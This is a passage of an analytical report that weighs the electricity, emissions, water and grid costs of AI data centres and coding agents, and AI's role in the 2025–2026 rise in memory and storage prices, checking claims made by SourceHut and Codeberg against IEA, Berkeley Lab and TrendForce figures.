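Only the second calculation shows whether using an agent reduces emissions, since the rest of the programmer's footprint continues either way. The agent would have to save about 1 hour 48 minutes of laptop use to offset the electricity it uses on the middle estimate, and more than six and a half hours on the high estimate. The programmer would also have to switch the laptop off for that time, but most people would probably read the patch, correct it and start on something else.

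The first calculation still has some value as a measure of productivity. If the programmer spends the saved hour on other useful work, the project gets more done for the same living emissions. That may be a good reason to use an agent, but it doesn't mean the agent lowers anybody's footprint.

### Local and hosted models

A model that a contributor runs at home uses no water on site, because the computer needs no cooling tower. The power plants that supply its electricity still use water, and power plants also account for most of the estimated water use of a hosted model.

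Whether a local model uses less electricity than one in a data centre depends on the model's size and on how many prompts are processed together. People usually run smaller models at home, and Mistral AI found that a model's impact is roughly proportional to its size for the same number of tokens. But an accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and a data centre can share each read among many people's prompts, which a home computer with one user mostly can't do. Elsworth and colleagues report that two benchmarks of the same open model, with 70 billion parameters, differed sixfold, at about 0.28 and 1.7 Wh per prompt. Differences in batching probably explain part of the gap, although the benchmarks differed in other ways too.

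Sharing helps less with an agent's long conversations. Each conversation has its own cache, which the accelerator must reread separately. In Vartziotis and colleagues' model, cutting the batch from 64 prompts to 4 raised the total by only about 13%. If they are right that rereading accounts for most of the total, a data centre loses much of its advantage over a home computer for this kind of work.

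The energy use of local models, at least, is easy to measure. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) reports the energy used by processors and memory for programming tasks on three kinds of hardware. It compares asking a model directly with using one, two or four agents. Energy use generally rose with the number of agents, although agents occasionally used less because they produced shorter output. A contributor can run a simpler version of this test with a plug-in power meter.

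If a desktop computer drew an extra 300 watts while running a local model, it would match the middle estimate for the hosted patch in 18 minutes and the high estimate in 66 minutes. A small model that finished in five minutes would use 25 Wh, well below the middle estimate. One that ran for an hour and then failed would use 300 Wh, and the contributor would still need a patch.

Whether a local or a hosted model causes lower emissions also depends on which runs on cleaner electricity. A local model powered by a contributor's solar panels may cause lower emissions than one in a data centre supplied by gas. On a coal-heavy grid, an efficient local model may cause higher emissions than a less efficient hosted one. Generating 300 Wh emits about 10 grams of carbon dioxide on Sweden's grid and about 180 grams on Poland's.

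## How much data centres use in total and how much of it is for AI

Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, and AI used roughly a third of that. One generated patch adds almost nothing to these totals, but SourceHut and Codeberg object to the totals themselves and to the effects of data centres on nearby places.

### World and US totals

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The world used 28,600 TWh, according to the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh a year by 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

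This forecast has hardly changed in a year. In 2025 the agency's *Energy demand from AI* projected 945 TWh for 2030, up from about 415 TWh in 2024 according to REGlobal, which reprinted the analysis. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary by a reviewer of the 2025 report, says the only significant revision was to the fastest-growing scenario, which the IEA scaled back because developers can't build quickly enough. The agency published its general outlook in November 2026, and Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the outlook's main scenarios changed little despite the energy crisis that began in the Strait of Hormuz.

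Forecasts for the United States are much less settled. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2026), estimates that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption. It forecasts growth of 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, or between 5.5% and 6% of national consumption. The IEA puts the share higher, at roughly 7%, according to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*. The two estimates may cover different things, since Smith and colleagues leave out cryptocurrency mining, for example.

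Smith and colleagues' central estimate is that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, which is 11.8% of the country's electricity and as much as 60 million average American homes use. Their full range is 521 to 843 TWh, but the ends are unlikely because they require all the uncertain factors to turn out low or all of them to turn out high.

The laboratory has lowered its estimate of past consumption, mainly because chip companies shipped fewer AI processors than analysts had thought. Its previous edition put consumption in 2023 at 176 TWh, the figure that the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) still uses, while the new edition's growth rate implies about 168 TWh. The laboratory still forecasts steep growth. Its new central estimate for 2028 is 464 TWh, which is in the middle of the previous edition's range, a share of between 6.7%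 and 12%.

The American and world forecasts don't fit together very well. If the US uses 649 TWh in 2030 and the world uses 950 TWh, other countries will use about 300 TWh, up from the roughly 250 TWh that the same sources imply for 2025. Such slow growth is hard to believe, because companies are building data centres in many of those countries, and *The IEA Weighs in* mentions more than 6 GW of planned capacity in Southeast Asia alone. Either the laboratory's US forecast is too high or the IEA's world forecast is too low. In 2025 the IEA expected the US to use only about 430 TWh in 2030.

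| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| World data centres (IEA) | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| Share of world electricity | 1.7% | about 3% |
| US data centres (Smith and colleagues) | about 234 TWh | 649 TWh |
| Share of US electricity | between 5.5% and 6% | 11.8% |

### How analysts separate AI from other computing

A data centre's electricity meter doesn't distinguish between a chatbot and a payroll system. Analysts therefore estimate AI's part from the equipment. Smith and colleagues do it in five steps:

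1. **Count the chips.** Market researchers estimate shipments of AI accelerators. The total was just over seven million in 2024, and the forecast for 2030 is 19 million.
2. **Assign them to servers.** Most servers of this kind hold two, four or eight accelerators.
3. **Work out how many are still running.** The researchers assume that an AI server lasts five years on average. On that basis, 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers in American data centres had accelerators in 2024.
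4. **Estimate each server's average power.** This depends on its maximum power and on how busy it is.
5. **Add cooling and power conversion.** These add about 14% in buildings that serve AI.

The fourth step is the hardest. If a server has a rated (maximum) power of *R*, works for a fraction *u* of the time and draws a fraction *i* of its rated power when idle, its average power is roughly *R* × [*u* + *i*(1 − *u*)]. (In the full model, a busy server may draw less than its rated power.) For inference, Smith and colleagues assume that *u* will be 20% in 2030 and that *i* is 20%. A server rated at 10 kW would then average 3.6 kW, of which 1.6 kW would come from idle time.

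If both fractions were 30%, the same server would average 5.1 kW. With the same number of servers, this change raises the researchers' forecast for American data centres from 649 to 782 TWh. They took the 20% idle figure from laboratory measurements, and a hardware architect at a chip company confirmed it. Other industry experts told them that idle power could reach 50% in commercial data centres, because operators keep servers more active so that they respond quickly. The low figure for how busy the servers are also comes from conversations with experts, since operators publish very little about it.

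The number of accelerators that companies will ship is also uncertain. Forecasts for 2030 fell by as much as half from one set of market research to the next, while revenue forecasts rose, because the market was moving to fewer, more powerful chips. Companies such as Google and Amazon also design custom accelerators, and rarely say how many they install or where. Smith and colleagues assume that all of these are in the US, although they know that Google runs some of its own in Taiwan and the Netherlands. This could explain part of the gap between their forecast and the IEA's, but not all of it, because their forecast for 2030 is still 578 TWh when they cut future shipments of all accelerators by 15%.

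In the central forecast, AI servers use 55% of American data centres' electricity in 2030. Adding their share of cooling and power conversion would bring this to about 62%.

The IEA classifies data centres as AI-focused or conventional by building rather than by server, and its growth rates imply a figure for the AI-focused ones. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the agency, projects that consumption will triple between 2025 and 2030 in data centres optimised for AI and rise by 40% in conventional ones. With totals of 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030, if AI-focused data centres used *A* TWh in 2025, then 3*A* + 1.4(485 − *A*) = 950, and *A* is about 170. They would have used about 35% of data centres' electricity in 2025, or 0.6% of the world's, and would use a little over half of data centres' electricity in 2030. Because "tripling" is a rounded figure,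 the true number for 2025 could easily be anywhere from 150 to 195 TWh.

AI is responsible for most of the recent growth. The IEA reports that electricity consumption in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If they used the estimated 170 TWh that year, their consumption rose by about 56 TWh, out of an increase of about 70 TWh for all data centres.

The two methods give similar shares for 2030, which slightly supports both estimates. But Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own, so both could be wrong in the same way.

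### How much is for generative AI, and for programming?

"AI" in these estimates includes a lot of software that isn't generative and that an open-source project's rule about LLMs wouldn't cover. Accelerators also run systems that recommend videos, choose advertisements and recognise faces. Google's and Meta's chips made up most of the custom accelerators shipped in 2024, in nearly equal shares, and Meta has used its own largely to rank posts and advertisements.

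Smith and colleagues divide AI's electricity use only into training and inference. They assume that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and that this share will fall to about 20% by 2030. *The IEA Weighs in* says that the balance had moved decisively to inference by 2026. It also says that chatbot queries make up a shrinking part of the total, and that nobody has a good idea of how much electricity autonomous agents, business software and video generation need.

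Ordinary chatbot questions can't account for much of the electricity data centres use. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search worldwide, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request.

The estimates in the previous section allow a rough guess at how much electricity AI uses for programming. If ten million programmers each used an agent at Couch's rate of 1.3 kWh a day for 230 days a year, they would use about 3 TWh, or 2% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. If 30 million programmers used agents as heavily as Hausfather did, at about 1,100 kWh a year each, they would use about 33 TWh, or 19%. Both numbers of programmers are hypothetical, and the second case would require a large part of the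 world's programmers to be heavy users. Programming is therefore probably a minority of AI's electricity use, but it could be a substantial one, and training would add to these amounts.

AI's electricity use is also growing despite large gains in efficiency. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by a factor of at least ten each year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If every task had become ten times more efficient, they could have done fifteen times as many of the same tasks with that electricity. The main companies reported only about three times as many users, so people and their agents are evidently giving the models much heavier work. Economists call it a rebound effect when growth in use cancels some or all of the savings from greater efficiency. Some of this growth would have happened without the efficiency gains,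 because the models also became much better. But the evidence so far does not support the argument that AI will soon need less electricity because it is becoming more efficient.

### From electricity to emissions

The IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centres' electricity to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be about 2% of emissions from all electricity generation. This implies current emissions of about 175 million tonnes. Spread over 485 TWh, that is about 360 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to the average for American electricity. At that rate, electricity for AI-focused data centres caused about 60 million tonnes of emissions in 2025.

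These are average emissions. An analyst divides a grid's total emissions by its total output and applies the same rate to every user. Marginal emissions are the extra emissions that result from extra demand. If a grid gets most of its power from hydroelectric dams that are already running at full output, other power stations have to supply a new data centre, and they may burn gas or coal. The average rate would then make the data centre look much cleaner than it is.

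Data centres worldwide added 70 TWh of electricity use in 2025. Generating that much electricity would emit about 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from efficient gas plants, at roughly 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, or about 70 million tonnes from coal plants, at about 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour.

| Source of the extra 70 TWh | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| The average mix for data centres | 25 million tonnes |
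| Gas plants | 28 million tonnes |
| Coal plants | 70 million tonnes |
| New wind and solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built | close to zero |

The world average for emissions is close to the figure for gas, so using it is a big mistake only if the extra power comes mostly from coal or from additional clean plants. Over several years, the emissions depend on which power stations companies build to meet the demand. Solar power met over a quarter of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2025, with natural gas next, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. The true figure is probably a mixture of those in the table.

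Some data centres are getting their own gas plants because a grid connection takes too long. Kauf counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for data centres in the US, including proposals. Most may never run. The IEA checked satellite images and found that about a fifth of the projects had begun clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be supplying data centres by 2030, mostly in the US.

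An isolated gas plant needs spare turbines for breakdowns and surges, and the IEA estimates that its capacity must exceed demand by 30% to 70%. So 15 to 27 GW of turbines could supply roughly 9 to 21 GW of data centres. If those data centres ran constantly, powering them would emit between 30 and 70 million tonnes a year at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and more if developers chose small, inefficient turbines. This is serious because a gas plant built in 2028 could run for decades. But data centres are not the main reason worldwide orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the agency's view that they were "not the direct cause", and Kauf attributes the surge to a general rise in electricity demand, combined with data centres in some regions.

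Technology companies buy more renewable electricity than any other industry. They buy most of it through power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts for the output of a particular wind or solar farm. By 2027 these contracts are likely to cover more than half of data centres' electricity, according to *The IEA Weighs in*.

A company can "cover" its data centres' electricity use in its accounts by buying as much solar power in a year as they use, even if they run on gas every night. Companies therefore report emissions both with and without credit for such purchases. Google's emissions rate for 2024, for example, is nearly three quarters lower with the credit. The lower figure is fair if Google's contracts caused the wind and solar farms to be built. If the farms would have been built anyway, Google has only bought the right to claim their output, and the electricity left for other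 customers is dirtier.

### Does AI take clean power from other sectors?

SourceHut's staff object that AI takes "a large portion of the green energy coming onto the grid" that other sectors need. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, has published a similar argument from campaign groups that if data centres take renewable power other sectors need, they shift emissions to those sectors rather than reduce them.

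Renewable generation worldwide should grow by about 1,000 TWh a year until 2030, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. The IEA forecasts that data centres' electricity use will grow by about 93 TWh a year over the same period, with AI-focused ones accounting for nearly 70 TWh of that. Even if all the extra electricity for AI came from new wind and solar farms, it would take up only about 7% of the new renewable supply.

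SourceHut's reasoning is stronger than its choice of adjective. The IEA expects world electricity consumption to grow by about 1,050 TWh a year between 2025 and 2027, so new demand will use up roughly all the new renewable power, leaving very little to replace existing coal and gas plants. Any large new use of electricity therefore keeps emissions higher than they would otherwise be, even if it runs entirely on solar power, because that power could have replaced coal. Using 70 TWh of clean power a year to replace coal instead would cut annual emissions by about 70 million tonnes. But the same reasoning applies equally to air conditioning, electric cars and new factories, so it isn't a reason to give up AI rather than one of those.

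The claim fits the United States much better. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to The Deep Dive, and Smith and colleagues expect them to account for a third of the growth between 2024 and 2030. Closing fossil-fuel plants would be considerably easier if the country built fewer data centres.

SourceHut leaves out the possibility that demand for AI pays for clean power stations that nobody would otherwise have built. Whether it does depends on the contract. An agreement to buy the output of an existing nuclear plant adds no clean power unless the plant would otherwise have closed. A contract for a new solar farm may add some, although another buyer might have signed it. Technology companies have also made agreements for 45 GW of small modular reactors, a new type of nuclear plant. These could add a great deal of clean power,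 but Kauf's chart shows that some of the agreements are conditional, and the reactors take too long to build to reduce emissions much before 2030.

### As much electricity as India?

SourceHut's staff also say that planned AI infrastructure should create electricity demand comparable to India's. India's grid supplies roughly 1,700 TWh a year. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, a little over half of India's supply, and AI-focused ones to use about 510 TWh, or 30% of it. As a forecast for this decade, the staff's claim is too high by a factor of about three.

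The data centres that companies say they would like to build may together use as much electricity as India, which is about 1,700 TWh a year, or a constant supply of 194 GW. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of the grid capacity they request, so projects would have to request around 390 GW in total to match India. In Britain alone, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. That is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. However, developers often propose more than they can finance or connect, and the IEA warns that some planned projects won't go ahead.

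The comparison could also come true later. If the electricity use of AI-focused data centres kept tripling every five years, it would reach India's present consumption in about 2035 or 2036. The IEA thinks growth after 2030 could be faster than it now expects, once factories have caught up with orders for chips and electrical equipment. But India's consumption will also have grown by then. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts a 7% increase in India in 2026 alone. That is about 120 TWh, more than data centres worldwide are likely to add that year on the IEA's forecast.

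### Water

The American averages from the Riverside research group, which the previous section used for a single patch, also give a rough national total for water use. Data centres evaporate about 0.55 litres on site for each kilowatt-hour their machines use, and power plants and reservoirs evaporate about 3.1 litres for each kilowatt-hour the building takes from the grid. At these rates, the 192 TWh used in 2024 would mean about 70 billion litres on site and 600 billion litres elsewhere. The on-site figure is about what 380,000 average American homes use indoors, which is well under 1% of the country's homes. Both totals cover all computing, so AI's share would be smaller.

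A national total is a poor guide to local water shortages, because data centres are concentrated in a small number of places. The best-known case is The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people on the Columbia River in Oregon. Records that the city released in 2022, after a legal dispute with a newspaper, showed that Google's data centres there had used 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) in 2021. This was more than a quarter of the city's water use, but less than 2% of the national on-site total above.

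The records from The Dalles describe a year before ChatGPT existed, so they are evidence about data centres but not about generative AI. Using a quarter of a city's water supply also doesn't necessarily cause a shortage. Whether residents suffer depends on how much water the rivers and wells can provide in a dry summer, and on who pays for any new pipes and treatment works. Codeberg's claim that communities already face higher drinking-water bills because of data centres for LLMs needs evidence about these local conditions, but its announcement doesn't name a community where this has happened.

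The design of a data centre makes a large difference to its environmental impact. Dry coolers may use more electricity, but they are worth it in a dry region with plenty of solar power, which needs very little water. An evaporative cooling tower may do less harm in a wet region with a strained grid.

### Local grids and household bills

Data centres also strain particular parts of the electricity network. Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the US, Kauf finds that 19 are within 65 km of a city with at least 100,000 people. AI data centres are also unusually difficult to supply because their demand can change suddenly. Thousands of accelerators may start or stop a calculation together, and the IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of a data centre's rated capacity within a second. Grid operators don't normally let a large customer do this, because they have to balance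 supply and demand continuously. Batteries at the data centre can smooth the swings, and the IEA thinks 20 to 25 GW of them could be installed by 2030.

SourceHut's staff say that "the average energy consumer often pays the bill" for AI's electricity, and Codeberg says that many communities already have higher electricity costs. According to the IEA, the effect on bills depends on the local electricity system. Much of what households pay covers power stations, cables and substations, which cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. A new customer can therefore lower everyone's bills by sharing these fixed costs, or raise them by making new equipment necessary.

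Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh a year. If the existing equipment can supply it, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on new plants and cables, and spreads this over all its customers, the fixed cost rises to 11.7 cents. Households pay the same rate as before if the new equipment costs $200 million a year, or if a regulator makes the data centre pay for anything above that.

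The evidence on whether data centres have raised electricity prices is mixed. Kauf compares changes in electricity demand and inflation-adjusted retail prices between 2019 and 2024 in American states and in European and Asian countries. Faster growth in demand didn't necessarily go with higher prices. This is evidence against the idea that data centres always raise bills, but it can't show what prices would have been without them, since a state may attract data centres because its electricity is cheap.

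PJM runs the grid for Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and for all or part of twelve other states. It holds auctions in which power stations are paid for promising to be available. In 2025 PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of these promises for the year beginning that June. That is about $140 for each of the roughly 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay part of it.

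The auction pays every power station the same price, so a small shortage raises payments even to plants that have been running for decades. Much of the $9.3 billion is therefore a transfer from customers, through their bills, to the owners of power stations, just as a higher price for drives is a transfer from Codeberg to the drives' manufacturers.

These findings are compatible because Kauf's comparison ends in 2024, before the higher payments began, and the market monitor looked at a region where supply had become tight. Together they support a narrower version of the forges' claim: data centres have raised costs for households in at least one very large region, and can do so wherever they arrive faster than new power stations. They don't support the claim that this happens everywhere, and they don't separate AI from other computing.

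### Frankfurt

Codeberg says that data centres already use 40% of Frankfurt's electricity, that demand is rising, and that the companies want to meet it with fossil fuels. The percentage is plausible, since the energy think tank Ember reported in 2025 that data centres used between 33% and 42% of the electricity in Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt in 2023.

Codeberg cites the figure in a passage about data centres "built specifically for training LLMs", but Frankfurt became a hub for data centres long before LLMs. It has one of the world's largest internet exchanges, where networks connect to each other, and many banks that want their computers nearby. If Frankfurt's data centres had the same mix of work as data centres worldwide, AI would use about 14% of the city's electricity. The real share may well be lower, because companies that train models don't need to be near a stock exchange and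 can build where land and power are cheaper.

Comparing data centres with a single city's electricity consumption can also mislead, because Frankfurt's data centres serve customers across Germany and beyond. The percentage is useful for judging the strain on Frankfurt's cables and substations, and how little capacity is left for heat pumps and electric buses until the grid is expanded. It is a poor measure of AI's effect on the climate, for which the relevant figure is the 0.6% of the world's electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

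## How far AI explains the price of memory and storage

AI is the main reason memory and storage have become so expensive, although the industry's usual cycle, the retirement of older chips and stockpiling have also contributed. A common DRAM chip cost $28 in November 2026, more than 20 times its price in September 2023. Codeberg's example of a drive that now costs 5.3 times as much is consistent with what other buyers have paid.

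### How AI orders make ordinary memory scarce

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of the world's DRAM. NAND flash has a few more suppliers. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) gives Samsung 25% of NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 22% and the Chinese company YMTC 14%. A memory factory takes years to plan and build, so these companies can't raise output much when orders suddenly increase. They mostly have to decide which chips to make in their existing factories and which customers get them.

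Factories make memory chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) cites a Micron executive's estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. At that ratio, if the makers moved 20% of their DRAM wafers to HBM, they would lose 20% of their ordinary DRAM and gain HBM equal to less than 7% of their former output.

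AI companies also buy huge amounts of ordinary memory, which the usual explanation for the shortage leaves out. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company, reports in *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) that the shift from training to inference led cloud companies to build more general-purpose servers alongside their AI servers. Its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) describes general-purpose servers as the main platform for the memory that AI agents need. Coding agents that run in the cloud are part of this demand.

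Ordinary DRAM may now be more profitable than HBM. At the end of September 2026, large buyers paid an average of $133 for an 8-gigabyte laptop module of DDR5, the current generation of ordinary DRAM, according to a price table from TrendForce (2026). That is about $2.10 per gigabit (eight gigabits make a gigabyte). EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for the newest HBM in 2027. Since each gigabit of HBM takes three times the manufacturing capacity, a wafer of DDR5 could bring in more money than a wafer of HBM. Makers therefore have good reason to keep producing ordinary DRAM and to sell it to whoever will pay most.

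Those buyers are often cloud companies that sign multi-year contracts. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, counting deals it was still negotiating. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…4분기 가격 상승폭 둔화 전망* (심, 2026) reports that some contracts also include a maximum price. Buyers without long-term contracts have to compete for what remains. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. World shipments have been rising slightly, so the forecast probably refers to the memory left for buyers without contracts rather than total production.

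Competition for memory became more visible on 1 October 2025, when OpenAI said that Samsung and SK Hynix had signed letters of intent to supply its data centres, with a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. That is around 40% of the world's DRAM capacity, according to press reports. Letters of intent are not orders, so they don't show that OpenAI had already taken those wafers off the market. The announcement could still have raised prices by persuading other companies to buy early.

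On 3 December, Micron announced it would stop selling memory and SSDs to consumers under its Crucial brand, with shipments ending in February 2026. It said that growth in AI data centres had caused a surge in demand and that it wanted to improve supply for larger customers. This is unusually direct evidence of a maker turning from consumers to data centres. Micron continued to sell chips to other manufacturers, so some of its memory still went into ordinary computers.

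### Contract prices and spot prices

A contract price is the price a chip maker and a large customer, such as a laptop manufacturer, agree on for regular deliveries. A spot price is what traders and smaller companies pay for a batch of chips available now. Spot prices react faster. In late 2026, for example, the spot price of NAND fell by about 20% before the contract price fell at all.

Spot prices are also a better guide to what small buyers pay. In September 2023 an 8-gigabit chip of DDR4, the generation before DDR5, cost $1.45 on the spot market, according to TrendForce (2023), and $1.30 under contract. In late November 2026 the spot price was $42.71 and the contract price was $28. The premium for buying without a contract grew from about 12% to more than 50%.

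### Prices from 2023 to November 2026

The contract price of this chip is the most convenient long record of DRAM prices. The figures below come from DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service. Several also appear in KED Global's *Average fixed transaction DRAM price in Sept bottoms out at $1.30*, Wccftech's *DRAM & NAND Prices Witness Almost 20% Drop* and 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026).

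| Date | Contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | $4.10 |
| September 2023 | $1.30 |
| September 2024 | $1.70 |
| March 2025 | $1.35 |
| July 2025 | $3.90 |
| December 2025 | $9.30 |
| September 2026 | $26.00 |
| November 2026 | $28.00 |

DDR4 is an old type of memory, so its price could be misleading. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives broader figures from the research company Counterpoint. In the third quarter of 2026, the world's DRAM makers earned 369% more than a year earlier but shipped only about 4% more. The average price must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold in a year, although part of this reflects a shift towards more expensive products.

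The steepest increase came at the start of 2026. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that contract prices would rise by 90% to 95% for ordinary DRAM and 55% to 60% for NAND in one quarter. Prices have risen more slowly since then. The price of the DDR4 chip rose only 1.8% in November.

NAND followed a similar course. The type used in memory cards and USB sticks cost about $2.10 in December 2024 and $28.20 in November 2026, after its first monthly fall in 23 months. Makers are moving away from this type too, so its price overstates the rise for SSDs. VDURA, which sells storage systems, reported in February 2026 that the price of a 30-terabyte server SSD had risen from $3,062 in the second quarter of 2025 to $10,950 in the first quarter of 2026.

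Hard drives store data on magnetic discs instead of flash, and their prices have risen much less. VDURA put the increase at 35% over the same period. In January 2026 the German magazine ComputerBase found that retail prices for popular models had risen 46% on average since September. Cloud companies buy hard drives in bulk for data they don't need to read quickly, and Western Digital said early in 2026 that it had almost sold out for the year. A small host can still save a lot of money by keeping its backups on hard drives.

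Shop prices for memory have risen steeply too. In late 2023, 32 gigabytes of DDR5 cost about $110 in the United States, according to Tech4Gamers' *DDR4 And DDR5 RAM Prices Might Go Up By 8%* (2023). In *RAM Prices in 2027*, Pritchard (2026) gives an average of about $675 for November 2026, roughly six times as much. Neither source is very strong, but the trend in Japan is similar. In *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少*, 佐藤 (2026) surveyed computer shops in Tokyo and found a 128-gigabyte kit at ¥550,000 and only one 32-gigabyte kit for less than ¥60,000.

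### Causes other than AI

Memory prices move in cycles. High prices encourage makers to expand, the extra chips bring prices down, and the makers then cut production. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #RAM* records that Samsung's operating profit fell by 96% in the first quarter of 2023 and that the company announced production cuts. The price of the DDR4 chip had fallen by 68% in two years, so it would have had to triple just to return to its 2021 level, with or without AI. The price has risen 21-fold since the bottom of the slump, but 6.8-fold since September 2021.

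The production cuts can't explain much of the later rise by themselves. Samsung had sharply reduced its output of DDR4 by October 2023, yet the chip cost only $1.35 in March 2025. The slump may have mattered more by discouraging investment, because companies that have just lost a lot of money are slow to build factories. Makers have also deliberately limited output. TrendForce's July 2026 report attributes part of the rise in the price of memory for televisions and similar devices to "disciplined production cuts".

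The retirement of DDR4 explains more, especially in 2025. The online compilation *LPDDR4 / DDR4 Memory Spot Price Index* says that Samsung ended production of 8-gigabit DDR4 in April 2025 and that a large Chinese supplier had already moved to DDR5. Buyers who still needed the old chips rushed to get them. The contract price almost tripled between March and July, jumping 50% in July alone, and this was months before OpenAI's agreements. According to DIGITIMES's *DDR4 16Gb spot price falls after 2,200% surge as memory market polarizes* (2026), the spot price of a larger DDR4 chip rose more than 23-fold in about a year.

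However, manufacturers aren't retiring DDR5, and it has also become extremely expensive. In TrendForce's table for September 2026, an 8-gigabyte DDR4 laptop module costs $148, only 11% more than the DDR5 equivalent. DDR4's retirement explains why it costs more than DDR5, but not why both cost well over $100. The retirement is also partly linked to AI, since one reason to stop making DDR4 is to free capacity for HBM and server memory.

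Stockpiling made prices rise faster. *DRAM prices spike; stockpiling returns under AI-driven supply strain* (Li, 2026) describes hoarding and purchases by companies that expected prices to go up. TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026) reports that the spot price of a common DDR4 chip rose by nearly 10% in one January update, while suppliers and traders held back stock. But stockpiling mostly brings purchases forward, and a laptop maker with a full warehouse can stop buying for a while. By July, PC makers with large stocks of SSDs were resisting further price increases. Stockpiling can therefore explain a sudden jump, but it is a poor explanation for prices that stay high for over a year.

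Tariffs are a minor cause at most. The threat of American tariffs may have encouraged some companies to order early in 2025. But a tariff would have to be about 500% to multiply a price by six, and American tariffs don't apply to memory sold in Tokyo or drives delivered to Berlin.

### The evidence for AI as the main cause

TrendForce's *2026 Memory Price Forecast* (October 2025) already named AI servers as the main cause and mentioned makers' preference for their most profitable products. A research company's opinion isn't proof, but the pattern of demand since then supports it.

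Consumers are not driving the rise in memory prices. Laptop and phone makers have struggled to pass on the cost, and their customers have bought less, which would bring prices down in an ordinary cycle. But Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that demand for server SSDs, measured by capacity, will grow by more than 80% in 2026 as cloud companies expand inference. TrendForce expected server SSDs to be the only type of memory whose price would rise faster in the fourth quarter than in the third.

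In late 2026, Chinese cloud companies sharply reduced their SSD orders for 2027 because they couldn't get enough AI processors, already had large stocks and were earning less from AI than they had hoped. American companies ordered more, but not enough to make up the difference, and forecasters began to expect lower NAND prices. Chinese companies also ordered less server DRAM, but American companies took all the DRAM they gave up, and forecasters still expect a shortage. This suggests that AI demand affects prices, since expected prices fell where that demand weakened. However, YMTC was expanding its NAND production at the same time, which may also have lowered the NAND forecasts.

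### Why there is no reliable percentage

Market researchers name AI as the main cause of the price rise but do not appear to have published an estimate of its share. That share would be hard to define, even with perfect data.

Suppose that buyers outside AI reduce their purchases by about 2% when the price rises by 10%. If they can get only a fraction *q* of the memory they used to buy, the price is multiplied by roughly (1/*q*)⁵. Now suppose that AI companies take 20% of that memory, and that production cuts remove another 10%:

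| What reduces the supply | Left for other buyers | Price compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Production cuts only | 90% | 1.7 times |
| AI only | 80% | 3.1 times |
| Both | 70% | 5.9 times |

Without AI, the price in this example would be 1.7 times its old level instead of 5.9 times, so 86% of the increase would disappear. Without the cuts, 59% of it would disappear. The two percentages add up to 145% because each cause raises the price more when the other has made memory scarce. It would be true in one sense to say that AI caused 86% of the rise, but that wouldn't mean everything else caused only 14%.

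The numbers in the example are hypothetical, but the example shows why a moderate increase in demand can multiply a price. People who need memory for a server or phone can't use much less of it, so the price has to rise a long way before enough of them decide not to buy.

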